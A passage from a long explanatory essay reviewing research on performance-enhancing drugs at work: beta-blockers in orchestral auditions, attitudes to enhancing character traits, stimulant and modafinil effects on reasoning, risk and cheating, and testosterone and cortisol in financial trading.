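The real increase was probably smaller. Only 447 players answered in 2015, and ICSOM gives no response rate. The survey grew out of a documentary film about performance anxiety, a subject likely to attract musicians who suffer from it. Reported use of other remedies also rose between the two surveys, from 17 to 74 per cent for physical exercise and from 9 to 33 per cent for yoga. Musicians may have taken up all these remedies over the same period, but it is more likely that the second survey reached people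 who were more interested in remedies.

Trying beta-blockers is also different from relying on them. In 2015, 31 per cent of players were taking them, and another 36 per cent had tried them but were not taking them.

Kuwabara and colleagues (2024) surveyed 311 American musicians and found that 57 per cent took beta-blockers for auditions, according to the University of Iowa's *Medical Management for Performance Anxiety*. Only 40 per cent of these musicians played full-time in an ensemble, so beta-blocker use extends beyond the big orchestras.

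*Medical problems of musicians*, a 1989 review, describes musicians' use of beta-blockers without a doctor's supervision as frequent. Most musicians now get their pills from a general practitioner, according to Saltzstein, but some still share them with friends. Sharing them is risky because beta-blockers can be dangerous for some people, including those with asthma.

### Do auditions drive the use?

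Saltzstein's interviewees said that an audition for a single flute or clarinet opening can draw 150 to 200 highly trained applicants. In the first round they play short, difficult excerpts, and the panel listens for mistakes to cut the field to about ten. A player whose hands shake for a few seconds may be eliminated. Most interviewees assumed that their competitors would be on some kind of drug, and a conservatory professor said students worried about being the only nervous person in the room.

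The surveys confirm that auditions are the main occasion for taking beta-blockers. Of those who had tried them, 72 per cent in 1987 said they would use them for an audition, and 90 per cent in 2015 said they would consider it. But the figure for ordinary orchestral concerts rose much faster, from 4 to 36 per cent. Among all respondents, that is a rise from about 1 to 25 per cent. Some of the rise may come from the wording, since "would consider" is a weaker commitment than "would use". Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because a player in a concert may still fear the conductor or her colleagues, but she already has the job and is not trying to beat 150 other people.

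Auditions also differ from the race between two equal runners because beta-blockers help nervous people most. Suppose one clarinettist plays at 90 out of 100 whether or not anyone is listening, while another plays at 95 in her practice room and 85 in front of a panel. The calm player wins if neither takes the drug, but the nervous one wins if both take it and it works perfectly. Universal use therefore changes who gets the job, arguably for the better, because the orchestra hires the more skilled musician.

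Beta-blocker use puts pressure on musicians who would rather do without the drugs. Most of the players Saltzstein interviewed who had used beta-blockers did not enjoy performing on them. Some missed the adrenaline, and some worried that the drugs encourage accurate, uniform playing over artistic risk. She concludes that the drugs' effect has arguably been coercive. The musicians rarely described it that way, and those who abstained did not blame those who used the drugs.

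### Why archers are banned from taking it and violinists are not

The World Anti-Doping Agency forbids beta-blockers during competition in golf, darts, billiards and several other sports, and in archery and shooting it forbids them in training too. Keeping a steady hand under pressure is a large part of the skill in these sports, and a slower pulse gives a marksman more time to fire between heartbeats. The drugs don't help runners, because they limit how hard the heart can work. Greg Norman, a leading golfer in the years before the ban, recalled rivals who were visibly tense in practice rounds but seemed like different, calmer people in tournaments.

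Auditioning musicians take beta-blockers for the same reason. Many of Saltzstein's interviewees regarded the drug as medical treatment, like an asthma inhaler, or as equipment, like the strap that supports a bassoon. She doubts the medical account because some nervousness before a performance is normal and specialists recommend psychological therapy for severe cases. Her interviews suggest a simpler reason for the difference from sport, which is that music has no anti-doping agency.

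That cannot be the whole explanation, because an orchestra that cared about beta-blockers could ask its few finalists for a urine sample. Orchestras don't seem to care, and they have little reason to. A shooting federation ranks people by how well they shoot under pressure, so a drug that removes the pressure spoils the ranking, whereas an orchestra wants someone who will sound good in concerts. The cellist Adrian Bradbury, who has studied stage fright, told The Strad, a magazine for string players, that how well people play is what matters, provided the drug is medically safe for them.

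Musicians are somewhat uneasy about this. One player who regularly used beta-blockers was quick to tell Saltzstein about winning a national audition before ever taking them. Another said nobody wants to feel they won a job because of the drug.

The practice is now spreading to job interviews for highly paid positions. The drug has also become easier to get. Inside the Arts' *Just To Take The Edge Off* mentions a cellist who founded a company that arranges online consultations with doctors for people who want such medicines. Total prescriptions for propranolol are a poor measure of this trend, because doctors also prescribe it for migraine and high blood pressure. Saltzstein worries that candidates who need the drug to get a stressful job will also need it to do the job. Its growing use at ordinary concerts suggests that this may already have happened in orchestras.

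### Would people change their character as well?

One of Saltzstein's interviewees said that the drug "allows me to do what I know I can do". On this view, it removes an obstacle without changing her. A drug that made her less kind would be much harder to describe that way.

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of which traits young, healthy people would take a drug to improve. Participants rated how fundamental 19 traits were to a person's identity, placing reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness lowest and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness highest (Mind Hacks, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications*, 2008). The more fundamental a trait seemed, the less willing people were to enhance it. According to *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015), 26 per cent would take a drug to feel more comfortable when meeting new people,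 13 per cent to increase their empathy and 9 per cent to become kinder.

Participants' main worry about taking such drugs was that they would no longer be authentically themselves. Whether they found an enhancement morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

The reluctance also depended on the advertising. When a tagline presented the drug as enabling a person's true self instead of enhancing it, interest in changing a fundamental trait rose, and the preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. Riis and colleagues point to a real slogan for the antidepressant Paxil about getting "back to being you". Carter doubts that this would work for empathy or kindness, because the experiment used social comfort, which participants considered much less central to identity.

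All these questions were about having more of a trait. Someone who declines a kindness pill may think she is kind enough already, so her answer doesn't show much about whether she would give up some kindness to get ahead. There is indirect evidence that most people would find losing kindness worse than gaining it. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe research in which adults imagined changes in another person and thought that a change in moral traits such as empathy would alter who the person was more than a change in memory, personality or physical features. A manager who reduced her empathy might therefore seem like someone else to her friends, and perhaps to herself.

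People also object to some methods more than others. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* reports a survey of 293 Americans about a programme to increase empathy in school bullies, using either a pill or a video game. Respondents tended to reject the pill and were open to the game. If the same holds for reducing empathy, people who would refuse a drug to harden themselves might still accept a course, or a few years in a job, that has the same effect.

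### Later studies

The closest thing to a replication of Riis and colleagues' study appears at first to contradict it. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) asked 894 Americans about an imaginary brain stimulator with no side effects. They used 16 of the original traits, the eight most central to identity and the eight least central. Half the participants considered using the device on themselves and half on other people, either to enhance a healthy person or to repair a brain injury. Overall, whether a trait was central made no difference to their answers.

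But that average combines two opposite results. Medaglia and colleagues' coefficients imply that, on a five-point scale, people were about 0.18 points more willing to change central traits than peripheral ones in others, and about 0.17 points less willing in themselves. So the reluctance to change one's own character reappeared, though it was slight. The willingness to change other people's character is less reassuring, given how readily East German sports officials drugged their athletes. However, respondents in this study were imagining improvements such as more kindness, and some of the recipients had brain injuries.

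A much larger survey suggests that some people would refuse enhancement of any kind. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) gave 5,556 Americans descriptions of implants and genetic treatments for health, appearance or productivity. About 53 per cent would adopt the technology they read about. In the health and productivity scenarios, about 28 per cent would not adopt it however large the benefit. Calling the same change an enhancement instead of a restoration raised such refusals by about 9 percentage points, while severe side effects raised them by only 3.5.

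Most people who would never use the technology did not want to forbid it to others. In a competitive profession, they would have to work alongside enhanced rivals. If they kept refusing, some would lose promotions to people with fewer scruples about enhancement, and selection would change the profession even though the refusers themselves had not changed.

None of these studies put participants in competition. Medaglia and colleagues call some of their questions "zero-sum" because the device had a limited supply of energy to divide among a person's own traits, and participants did not have to imagine a rival who had already used it. Sattler and colleagues did vary how many friends took a drug, but that drug improved memory, which few people consider central to who they are.

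A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could ask managers to imagine competing for one promotion, offer them a drug that makes it easier to dismiss staff without losing sleep, and vary how many of the other candidates are taking it. If willingness to take the drug stayed near 9 per cent even when every rival took it, attachment to one's own character would substantially slow an enhancement race. If willingness rose to 40 or 50 per cent, the low figures that Riis and colleagues found would mostly reflect that their participants had nothing to lose by refusing.

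## What stimulants and modafinil do to judgement, risk-taking and honesty

Methylphenidate and amphetamine raise dopamine and noradrenaline levels in brain circuits that help people weigh rewards against risks and self-interest against moral rules. Most people who take stimulants for work want to keep going for longer, and few expect to become bolder or more honest. But a banker who takes one to finish a spreadsheet overnight might also become more or less willing to put misleading figures in it.

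Researchers have looked for such effects by giving healthy volunteers one of these drugs or a placebo, then testing them with puzzles, bets and opportunities to cheat. Most of the experiments are small. They usually measure the effects of one dose over a few hours, so they are weak evidence about people who take a stimulant every working day.

### More effort, poorer solutions

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested 40 people aged 18 to 35 on four days, at least a week apart. Each person took 30 milligrams of methylphenidate on one day, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine on another, 200 milligrams of modafinil on another and a placebo on the other day. Each day they worked on hard examples of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. It resembles everyday problems such as planning a delivery round,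 in which the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to check.

The participants had 10 or 12 items to choose from. A smaller version, with four items and a limit of 10 kilograms, is enough to distinguish good searching from bad:

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 13 | 2.2 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |

The obvious method, the greedy algorithm, is to pack the item with the most value per kilogram, then the next best that fits, and so on. Here that means packing A, which leaves no room for B or C, and then D, for a total of 18. A systematic searcher then tries leaving A out. She removes both items and packs B and C, for a total of 19, the best possible. She has made six moves and gained about 3.2 per move. A haphazard searcher might start with C and D (14), swap C for B (15), swap B for A (18), go back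 to B to check, and return to A. He has made ten moves, gained 1.8 per move and ended up with 18.

On the drugs, participants behaved more like the haphazard searcher. Compared with placebo, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle on methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine, and they made six or seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been chance. Participants found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and placebo. But they gained less per move on all three drugs, as if the puzzles had become about a point and a half harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full knapsack they tried also shared fewer items with the best one, which suggests that their choices had become more random. The final value of their knapsacks fell slightly, apparently by about 0.3 per cent of the maximum.

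The drugs also changed who did well. People who gained more per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug, and vice versa. For methylphenidate, the correlation between placebo and drug scores was −0.43. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people who were above average on placebo would fall below average on the drug. In Berentsen's model of doping, the drug helps the underdog more than the favourite, but these results suggest that a favourite who took a pill to stay ahead would tend to lose ground.

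This reversal needs replication before anyone relies on it. It concerns the gain per move, not the final result, and it comes from only 40 people. The correlation for dextroamphetamine was a weak −0.21. Oddly, people who responded well to methylphenidate tended to respond badly to dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs work in similar ways.

Extra effort may be more useful on problems where the main danger is stopping too soon. In *The effect of methylphenidate and mixed amphetamine salts on cognitive reflection*, Yechiam and Zeif (2021) asked regular users of these drugs three trick questions. One was like asking how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. The correct answer is five minutes, but 100 is tempting. Methylphenidate users averaged 1.40 correct answers if they had taken their drug that day and 0.95 if they had not. Users of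 amphetamine salts (Adderall) averaged 1.11 and 1.04, a difference that may be due to chance.

This study was larger, with 294 participants, but about half had an ADHD diagnosis and the researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so people who had taken a dose that day may have differed in other ways from those who had skipped one. Those who had taken a dose did not answer more slowly, which counts against the idea that they simply thought for longer.

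### Overconfidence

A pilot who knows she is too tired to fly can ask someone else to take over. A drug that kept her awake but left her unable to notice her own mistakes would remove that safeguard. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) tested for this in volunteers who did mental arithmetic and made visual judgements during 64 hours without sleep. Those on placebo got worse at the tasks but still judged their own performance well, as did those on 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine. Those on 300 milligrams of modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after a dose.

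Overconfidence on modafinil seems to be milder in people who have slept. Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004) went on to test rested volunteers in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2004 study found only a trend towards mild overconfidence, and that in a study by other researchers modafinil did not affect confidence.

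In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 people stayed awake overnight, took 300 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo early in the morning, and drove a simulator two hours later. On modafinil they kept to their lane better, but the drug had less effect on their speed control, their reaction times and how often they left the road. They also rated their own driving more highly, and the researchers suspected that the drug could make drivers overconfident on short trips.

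Van Cutsem and colleagues kept 11 Belgian military student pilots awake for 24 hours, once with two 200-milligram doses of modafinil and once with a placebo. The pilots pressed a key whenever a signal appeared. At four in the morning, they responded late about 12 times in ten minutes on placebo and three times on modafinil. On placebo, pilots who rated their own performance more highly tended to react faster, with correlations of −0.35 for ratings made before the test and −0.47 for ratings made after it. On modafinil, the ratings were not significantly related to reaction times.

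Van Cutsem and colleagues say this may be a sign of overconfidence, but they also offer an innocent explanation. On modafinil the pilots performed almost equally well all night, so they had few changes to predict and little chance to show skill at predicting them.

At each session the pilots also had to say whether they were safe to fly. They answered no in 15 per cent of sessions on placebo and 7 per cent on modafinil, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their greater confidence on modafinil may have been justified, since they were more alert, but nobody tested their flying. All 11 also guessed correctly when they had taken modafinil, so some of that confidence may have come from knowing they had taken it. The next afternoon, how sleepy they felt was a poor guide to their performance, because they felt sleepier after modafinil than after placebo but still reacted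 faster.

### Chasing losses and taking risks

Gamblers often raise their bets to win back what they have lost, much as an executive may keep funding a failing project. *In for a penny, in for a pound* (Campbell-Meiklejohn, Simonsen and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 20 people took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate and another 20 took a placebo before playing a game of this kind. Each of the 30 rounds began with a loss, which the player could accept or try to recover by gambling double or nothing. Three failed gambles would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 80. The chance of recovering the money was low, and players did not know what it was.

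Players on placebo became more cautious as the stakes rose and their losses mounted, while players on methylphenidate kept gambling at the same rate whatever the stake. All 40 were women playing with pretend money, according to Science News Explores' *Risk-taking linked to Ritalin*, and the researchers promised a real prize to the overall winner. Such a prize encourages players who are behind to gamble, because they lose nothing by falling further. Both groups had this incentive, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it leaves open whether the drug made players less afraid of losing or keener to win.

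Gross, Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Helping is Risky*, tested a larger sample of 154 people. Participants took 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 60 milligrams of atomoxetine or a placebo. Atomoxetine is another ADHD drug, but it does not raise dopamine in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward. Participants repeatedly chose between a guaranteed 15 units of money and a gamble that paid 26 or nothing. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would gamble until the chance of getting nothing passed about 42 per cent. By this standard, 90 per cent of people on placebo were risk-averse, compared with 78 per cent on methylphenidate.

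In another task, participants could keep 15 units or try to help a stranger. If the attempt succeeded, both got 13, and if it failed, both got nothing. Methylphenidate made people more willing to help when it was risky, although this effect was only just statistically significant. It did not change how generous they were when helping carried no risk. Atomoxetine changed neither. Methylphenidate therefore seems to have made people less cautious without making them care less about others.

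The evidence on risk is mixed. Yechiam and Zeif also asked their participants about two imaginary investments. Methylphenidate users chose the riskier option slightly more often on the drug and Adderall users slightly less often, but neither difference was significant. Two questions about imaginary money are a weak test, but a separate experiment with real money also found no effect.

### Does methylphenidate make people more honest?

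That experiment, reported in *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), was mainly about cheating. Participants took 30 milligrams of methylphenidate (49 people), 60 milligrams of atomoxetine (50) or a placebo (52). Each sat alone in a room, rolled a die under a cup 25 times and typed in the results. Before each roll, a computer displayed which three of the six numbers would pay £1. Nobody could check the rolls, but honest participants should win half of them on average.

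The placebo group reported winning 61 per cent of the time, the atomoxetine group 56.7 per cent and the methylphenidate group 53.7 per cent. By chance, half of the rolls should lose, so the extra 11 percentage points on placebo imply that people reported about 22 per cent of their losing rolls as wins, if nobody cheated to their own disadvantage. The same calculation gives about 7 per cent for methylphenidate. The difference in money was small, with the average participant claiming about £15.25 on placebo and £13.40 on methylphenidate.

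Kappes and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments in which everybody was honest, and only two produced a gap as large as this one. This rules out lucky dice as the explanation. But people differ in how much they cheat, and chance might have put a few more cheats in the placebo group. The ordinary statistical test allows for such differences and gives a p-value of 0.039, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Kappes and colleagues call for a replication. The atomoxetine result did not differ significantly from the placebo or methylphenidate result, so it is also unclear whether the effect is specific to methylphenidate.

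People on methylphenidate felt more energetic and reacted faster, but neither change explained the drop in cheating. The drug did not significantly affect their patience or their self-interest, measured by how much of £20 they gave to charity. Kappes and colleagues suggest that it may have made people more willing to put effort into resisting temptation and acting on their values. If so, it might not increase honesty in people who see nothing wrong with cheating.

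Hardly anyone can be taking or avoiding methylphenidate because it might make them cheat less. Kappes and colleagues offered 575 Americans $2 for correctly guessing how the drug affects cheating. About 36 per cent expected less cheating, 37 per cent expected more and 28 per cent expected no change. People who had used drugs to improve their performance guessed no better than the rest.

Kappes and colleagues also found no significant effect on risk-taking, which is hard to reconcile with the result from Gross and colleagues. The two experiments used the same drugs and doses on almost the same number of people, and six researchers worked on both, so they may have tested the same volunteers. One difference is that Gross and colleagues varied the chance of losing a bet, while Kappes and colleagues kept it at 50 per cent and varied the certain payment. But a general change in appetite for risk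 ought to appear with both kinds of bet.

### Drug, dose, sleep and baseline

Some of these disagreements probably arise because the same pill affects people differently. Sleep makes the biggest difference. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, a review, describes modafinil's benefits as much stronger after sleep loss than in rested people. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 rested men, 16 for each of three drugs, and compared each man's results on the drug with his results on placebo. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test. Caffeine shortened reaction times. Men on methylphenidate remembered about 21 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14 on placebo, but did no better at logical reasoning or working memory. With only 16 men per drug, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

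Other experiments on rested people have found some gains from modafinil. In one, reported in *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, the drug improved planning and memory for digits but slowed responses on several tasks. It may make people slower but more accurate, which would suit an accountant better than a trader.

A larger dose isn't reliably better. In *Does modafinil enhance cognitive performance in young volunteers who are not sleep-deprived?*, 100 milligrams improved immediate recall of digits. Both 100 and 200 milligrams improved pattern recognition, but the higher dose also slowed people down. The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from a single dose of 300 milligrams. Bowman and colleagues also chose doses at the high end of medical practice, because they think occasional users typically take that much. Someone who doubles the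 dose in response to a rival's success may therefore get more side effects and none of the benefit.

The drugs' effects also depend on a person's ability without them. *Pills or Push-Ups?* notes that both methylphenidate and modafinil seem to help low performers more than high performers. In *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity*, about 100 people learned by trial and error which options brought rewards, then had to relearn when the rewards changed. Methylphenidate had no consistent effect on the group as a whole, but its effect on initial learning relative to relearning depended on a person's working memory capacity.

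The effects may also differ by sex. PsyPost reports on a small trial in which methylphenidate reduced impulsivity in men but not in women. The loss-chasing experiment tested only women.

Some Belgian pilots reacted much faster on modafinil while others hardly benefited, and about 90 per cent of the variation in benefit came from stable differences between pilots. So a colleague's enthusiasm for modafinil is poor evidence of what it will do for anyone else. Van Cutsem and colleagues recommend that pilots try the drug in a test before they use it at work.

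### Why a useless drug can stay in use

Users can quickly tell whether a stimulant makes them feel better, but they need far longer to find out whether it improves their work. The men in the Repantis experiment felt less tired on methylphenidate but reasoned no better. If a pill reduced the share of an analyst's decisions that turn out well from 60 to 55 per cent, she would need to compare about 1,500 decisions made on the pill with 1,500 made without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. In many jobs, people never learn what the best decision would have been. Bowman and colleagues did not tell their participants whether they had found the best knapsack, so even someone who did worse on a drug could have been satisfied with their performance.

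In the doping game, two runners who wrongly believe a drug helps them can both keep taking it, even if it is useless or slightly harmful to their performance. Suppose the prize is the usual 100 and the drug costs the usual 5. The drug lowers a runner's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but both runners feel sharper on it and believe it adds 20. Both take it, so each wins half the time and can expect 45. A runner who stopped would win 55 per cent of the time and could expect 55, but she thinks stopping would leave her with 30. Good evidence about the drug would be enough to make her stop.

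That remedy may fail in an office where managers reward visible effort. If a bank promotes analysts who send emails at midnight, and cannot easily tell a good financial model from a mediocre one, a drug that increases an analyst's effort but lowers the quality of her work can still help her get promoted. She would then have a sound reason to keep taking it, and the bank's clients would suffer from her poorer work.

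## Testosterone, cortisol and risk-taking in finance

Someone who wanted to become bolder might try testosterone instead of a stimulant. If it made traders take more risks, and bolder traders earned more, their rivals would have a reason to take it too. Several early experiments suggested that testosterone makes men take more financial risks, but much larger ones have since found no effect.

### The winner effect

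In many species, an animal that wins a fight is more likely to win the next one. Biologists call this the winner effect. In some of these species, testosterone rises in the winner and falls in the loser. The extra testosterone seems to help the winner in its next fight, and another win raises its testosterone again. Some studies of men in competition have found a similar pattern, but others have not.

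Coates and Gurnell (2017), in *Combining field work and laboratory work in the study of financial risk-taking*, argue that the same loop operates on trading floors. In a rising market most traders make unusually large profits, and winning raises their testosterone. They grow more confident and place larger bets, which pay off as long as prices keep rising. But animals with very high testosterone fight too often, stray into the open and neglect their young. Coates and Gurnell suspect that traders also reach a point where more of the hormone harms their judgement, so that they bet increasingly large sums at worsening odds and help turn a boom into a bubble.

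The theory attributes crashes to cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. A short burst prepares a person for effort, but weeks of high cortisol promote anxiety and a tendency to see danger where there is none. Traders in that state refuse to buy even when shares have become cheap, so prices fall further.

In this account, the market makes traders bolder or more timid as they work, without their choosing it. But if extra testosterone improved trading up to a point, a trader who had not been winning could get the same advantage from a testosterone gel.

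### Seventeen London traders

The best-known evidence comes from *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (Coates and Herbert, 2008). Coates and Herbert followed 17 male traders for eight working days, took saliva samples at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., and recorded each man's profit or loss. Traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* (Yong, 2008) reports that during one man's six-day winning streak, his profits reached twice their usual level and his testosterone rose by 76 per cent.

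Traders' cortisol rose with uncertainty, not with losses as Coates and Herbert had expected. Men whose daily results varied more had higher levels. The average level on the trading floor also followed the volatility of German bonds, which they were all trading. Volatility accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in that average, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on only eight days.

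None of this shows that testosterone caused the profits. Coates and Gurnell stress that the high testosterone came in the morning, before the afternoon's profits. But suppose a trader's strategy happens to suit the market that week. He wins on Monday, which raises his testosterone on Tuesday morning, and he wins again on Tuesday because his strategy still suits the market. His testosterone would predict Tuesday's profit without contributing to it. A good night's sleep might also both raise his testosterone and improve his trading.

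Coates and Herbert ruled out some other explanations. They asked the traders every day about personal news and food, and found that different men had high testosterone on different days, so no single market event was responsible. These checks don't exclude a lucky strategy or a good night's sleep. The main result concerns profit, which a trader can increase by concentrating better as well as by taking more risk. Yong notes that the eight days fell in an unusually calm period, so the study could not show what happens in a bubble or a crash.

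Researchers use volunteers and simulated markets to study how testosterone affects financial risk-taking because they cannot run the obvious test, which would be to give testosterone to half the traders at a bank. Herbert (2018), in *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, calls that test legally, practically and ethically impossible.

### Hormones in laboratory markets

*Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (Cueva, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) first reports an experiment in which 142 men and women traded shares in groups of about ten. The players knew each share was worth £1 on average, so anyone who paid much more was betting on reselling it for even more. Men with higher cortisol at the start made more trades. In the 11 groups that included men, higher average cortisol also went with prices further from £1. Testosterone did not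 predict the number of trades or how far prices were from £1, and neither hormone predicted who made money.

The researchers then gave 34 young men a dose of cortisol and 41 others three doses of testosterone gel over two days. Each man played an investment game once on the hormone and once on a placebo. On average, men put 70 per cent more money into volatile shares on cortisol and 46 per cent more on testosterone. Testosterone seemed to work by making the men more optimistic about prices, but it did not make them more confident of beating the other players. Neither hormone significantly changed their profits.

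These results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.030 for cortisol and p = 0.046 for testosterone). They came from 29 and 36 men, after dropouts and after Cueva and colleagues removed one extreme investor from each group.

Nadler, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *The Bull of Wall Street*, tested whether testosterone affects whole markets. They gave male traders testosterone or a placebo and had them trade a share that paid dividends. The share loses value as fewer payments remain. If it pays $1 a round on average, it is worth $10 with ten rounds left and $2 with two rounds left, and a trader who still bids $8 near the end is helping to sustain a bubble. Traders on testosterone bid higher and were slower to adjust to the share's real value, so their bubbles were larger and lasted longer.

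The cortisol results are harder to fit into the theory, which depends on the hormone making traders more cautious. The length of exposure may explain the difference. Coates and Gurnell describe an experiment in which volunteers took cortisol tablets three times a day for eight days. This raised their cortisol levels by 69 per cent, almost exactly the rise that Coates and Herbert had seen in the London traders. The volunteers' risk aversion increased by 44 per cent, but a single dose had no noticeable effect after 90 minutes.

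Prolonged stress may well make people cautious, but the two experiments found different effects from a single dose, perhaps because Cueva and colleagues used a large one. The eight-day experiment involved only 36 people, according to *Understanding Risky Behavior*, and some of them never received the hormone. It gives some support to the theory's account of crashes, but what happened to the testosterone findings is a reason not to rely on a study that small.

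### A thousand men

*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers gave a nasal gel to 1,000 men in Canada aged 18 to 45. For half of them it contained 11 milligrams of testosterone, which raises the level in the blood by 60 to 80 per cent. Neither the men nor the researchers knew who had received testosterone. Half an hour later, the men began a series of games for real money.

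The researchers had nine main predictions, based on earlier positive findings. Six of them concerned bargaining, trust, generosity and competition:

| Decision | Prediction for testosterone | Difference from placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to a partner who can reject it, out of $10 | Higher | +5.5 cents | −8.5 to +19.4 |
| Unfair offers rejected | More | +1.5 points | −2.6 to +5.6 |
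| Money entrusted to a partner, out of $10 | Less | +7.8 cents | −23.5 to +39.2 |
| Share of the entrusted money returned, after it has tripled | More | +0.4 points | −1.5 to +2.2 |
| Gift to another participant, out of $10 | Less | −3.7 cents | −29.6 to +22.3 |
| Men who chose to compete for their pay | More | +1.9 points | −4.1 to +7.9 |

All six differences are small enough to be due to chance. The other three predictions also failed. Men on testosterone were slightly less risk-averse than men on placebo, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.21). They were no less averse to losses, and the cost of giving to charity influenced them as much as it did the placebo group.

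A trial like this can put an upper bound on an effect, but it cannot prove that the effect is exactly zero. Dreber and colleagues found strong evidence that testosterone does not reduce risk aversion by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that limit, the average man on testosterone would be less risk-averse than about 60 per cent of men on placebo. A trader might still want an advantage that small, but he would have trouble noticing it in his own results.

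Small samples and multiple testing may explain why earlier studies found so much more. The ones with significant results had between 24 and 118 participants, and some contradicted each other. One found that testosterone made men offer less when bargaining, while another found that it made women offer more. Hormone experiments are expensive, so researchers tend to measure many things in each person. If they test a drug that does nothing on ten unrelated outcomes, they have a 40 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. Dreber and colleagues guarded against this by publishing their planned tests before they looked at the data and by setting a much stricter threshold for significance.

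*The Bull of Wall Street* and other studies cited evidence that testosterone makes people rely on intuition instead of thinking a problem through. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (2026) tested this with trick questions in a trial of 1,000 men, probably the same ones, since the number and method match. Men on testosterone did slightly but not significantly better than men on placebo. Testosterone also lowered the odds of greater confidence in their answers by about 28 per cent, although the researchers had expected it to make the men more confident. If that result holds up, testosterone is a poor choice for an executive who wants to feel more confident.

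Half an hour may be too soon for testosterone to change behaviour, but Nadler, Wibral and colleagues (2024), in *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete*, tested men about four hours and about a day after a dose. Their two trials, with 91 and 242 men, found no detectable effect on competing, confidence or risk-taking. Amos Nadler also led the earlier study of bubbles, so a rival group's scepticism can't explain the negative result.

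### Natural testosterone levels

Most studies compare people's natural hormone levels with their choices, rather than giving them hormones. The results are inconsistent. Some studies found that men with more testosterone take more risks, others found this link only in women, and *Low- and High-Testosterone Individuals Exhibit Decreased Aversion to Economic Risk* reports that people at both extremes were less risk-averse than those in the middle.

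*No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 52 studies with 17,340 participants. The average correlation between testosterone and risk-taking was −0.002, and the true average probably lies between −0.04 and 0.04. The link was no stronger in men than in women. Studies that used lotteries showed a correlation of 0.09, which would account for less than 1 per cent of the differences in risk-taking between people. That result may be due to chance, because the type of task made no significant difference overall.

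One weakness of the pooled figure is that 51 of its 94 measurements came from the lengths of people's fingers and only seven from experiments that administered testosterone. However, Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues got essentially the same result when they left out the finger measurements. Their search for studies ended in March 2023 and did not include the trial of 1,000 men, so that trial is separate evidence for the same conclusion.

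### What the trials leave open

We can learn little from a single dose about men who take testosterone for years, as some soldiers may after the Pentagon's screening programme. The trial of 50 underfed, hard-exercising men, in which testosterone failed to protect leg muscle, provides a little evidence about longer use. The men received weekly injections of testosterone or a placebo for 28 days and chose between safe and risky options involving imaginary money or lives. In *Testosterone enhances men’s sensitivity to the negative outcomes of risky choices*, Dolan (2023) reports that the men on testosterone took no more risks overall than those on placebo, and were more likely to play safe after a gamble went badly. But hunger lowers testosterone, and the injections only brought it back to near-normal levels.

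The effect of taking a high dose for months is therefore still unknown. This matters because rivals tend to raise the dose, as cyclists did with EPO. The University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles* mentions euphoria and mania among users of anabolic steroids, which could affect how someone trades, but not in a way an employer would want.

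The evidence on women is also limited, because the large trials tested only men. Dreber and colleagues cite one trial in which 200 menopausal women took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. The trial detected no effect on economic choices, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

Coates and Gurnell object more broadly that laboratory volunteers, who might win a few hundred dollars and can leave at any time, feel neither the euphoria of a young trader who sees a chance at real wealth nor the fear of one who faces bankruptcy. This is fair, and testosterone might conceivably matter only when the stakes are that high. But the objection applies equally to the laboratory experiments that supported the theory. Without those, the case that testosterone matters in markets depends mostly on a study of 17 men over eight days.

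Traders may also grow bolder after a winning streak for reasons that have little to do with hormones. A winner has more money, a better reputation with his boss and some evidence, possibly misleading, that he is good at his job. If these explain his boldness, the winner effect could be real on trading floors, but testosterone gel would not produce it in a losing trader.

### Fingers and faces

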